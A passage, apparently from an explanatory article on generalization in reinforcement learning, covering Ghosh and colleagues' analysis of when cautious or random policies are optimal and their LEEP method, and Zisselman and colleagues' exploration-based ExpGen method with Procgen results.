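| Guess "shirt", then any of the ten labels at random | −3.5 |
| Guess at random in fixed proportions, without memory | −1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.5 |

The first policy is wrong 40% of the time and then loses all 20 points. The last policy loses one point if the answer is "coat" and two if it is "dress", so its expected loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this process of elimination is the best possible policy. For an agent without memory, the best policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, here about 47%, 33% and 19% of the time. On training pictures, where the agent is certain of the label, all four policies are correct on the first guess, so training return gives no reason to prefer the best policy over the worst.

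A policy can even be optimal in 99% of the possible environments and still score worse on average than random play. Suppose pressing a switch earns 1 point in 99% of environments and loses 200 points in the rest, while waiting earns nothing. Always pressing it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step, and choosing at random between pressing and waiting averages half that loss.

These results complicate the test for invariance. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an ideal agent may act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in others. If an unfamiliar wall texture makes an agent less sure where the walls are, a more cautious policy may be the right response. The agent's action distributions would then differ greatly between the familiar and unfamiliar textures, and a researcher might count that difference against the agent.

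Ghosh et al.'s algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours, so it becomes more random where they disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not.

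### Exploration at test time

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that invariance can't solve games such as Maze and Heist. They imagine a maze whose walls and goal are hidden, so the observation is the same in every maze and therefore completely invariant. An agent with memory can still solve the training mazes by bumping into walls until it identifies the maze, then following a memorized route. When the researchers trained such an agent on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

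The experiment shows that removing differences between levels doesn't prevent memorization. It is weaker evidence against invariance as defined here, because the position of a wall affects the best action and an agent should respond to it. Ignoring the colour of the walls would still be useful but not enough, because the agent also has to work out a route it has never taken. This is consistent with the Procgen scores on new mazes, where reaching the cheese is worth 10 points and IDAAC averaged 5.6 to PPO's 5.5.

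Zisselman and colleagues found that learning to explore transfers better than learning to earn the games' normal rewards. They trained both kinds of agents on 200 levels. The exploring agents received a reward at each step for reaching an image unlike the earlier ones in the same episode.

| Game | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained on normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
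| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns measure different rewards, and a small gap could just mean that an agent explores badly everywhere. To rule this out, the researchers compared the training scores with those of hand-designed strategies, such as following one wall of the maze, and found the training scores close to the best possible. Exploration may transfer because a rule like wall-following depends only on nearby walls and works in any maze of this kind, whereas the shortest route to the cheese depends on the whole layout.

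Exploration alone doesn't win the game, and the exploring agent even avoids the cheese, because reaching it would end the episode and the reward for novelty. The full method, ExpGen, therefore also trains several agents on the normal reward. During a test episode, it follows these agents when they agree on an action. When they disagree, it explores until it reaches a place where they may agree again. The networks don't change during the test, so the result is zero-shot.

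With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. The best earlier method solved 66% of the mazes. LEEP also combines several agents, but it acts randomly when they disagree. In a maze, random actions often undo one another, while a trained explorer keeps moving into new corridors. ExpGen's agents are also trained differently from LEEP's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberate exploration.

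Zisselman and colleagues also trained the reward-seeking agents with IDAAC, and they report that this combination achieved the best results to date on all 16 games.
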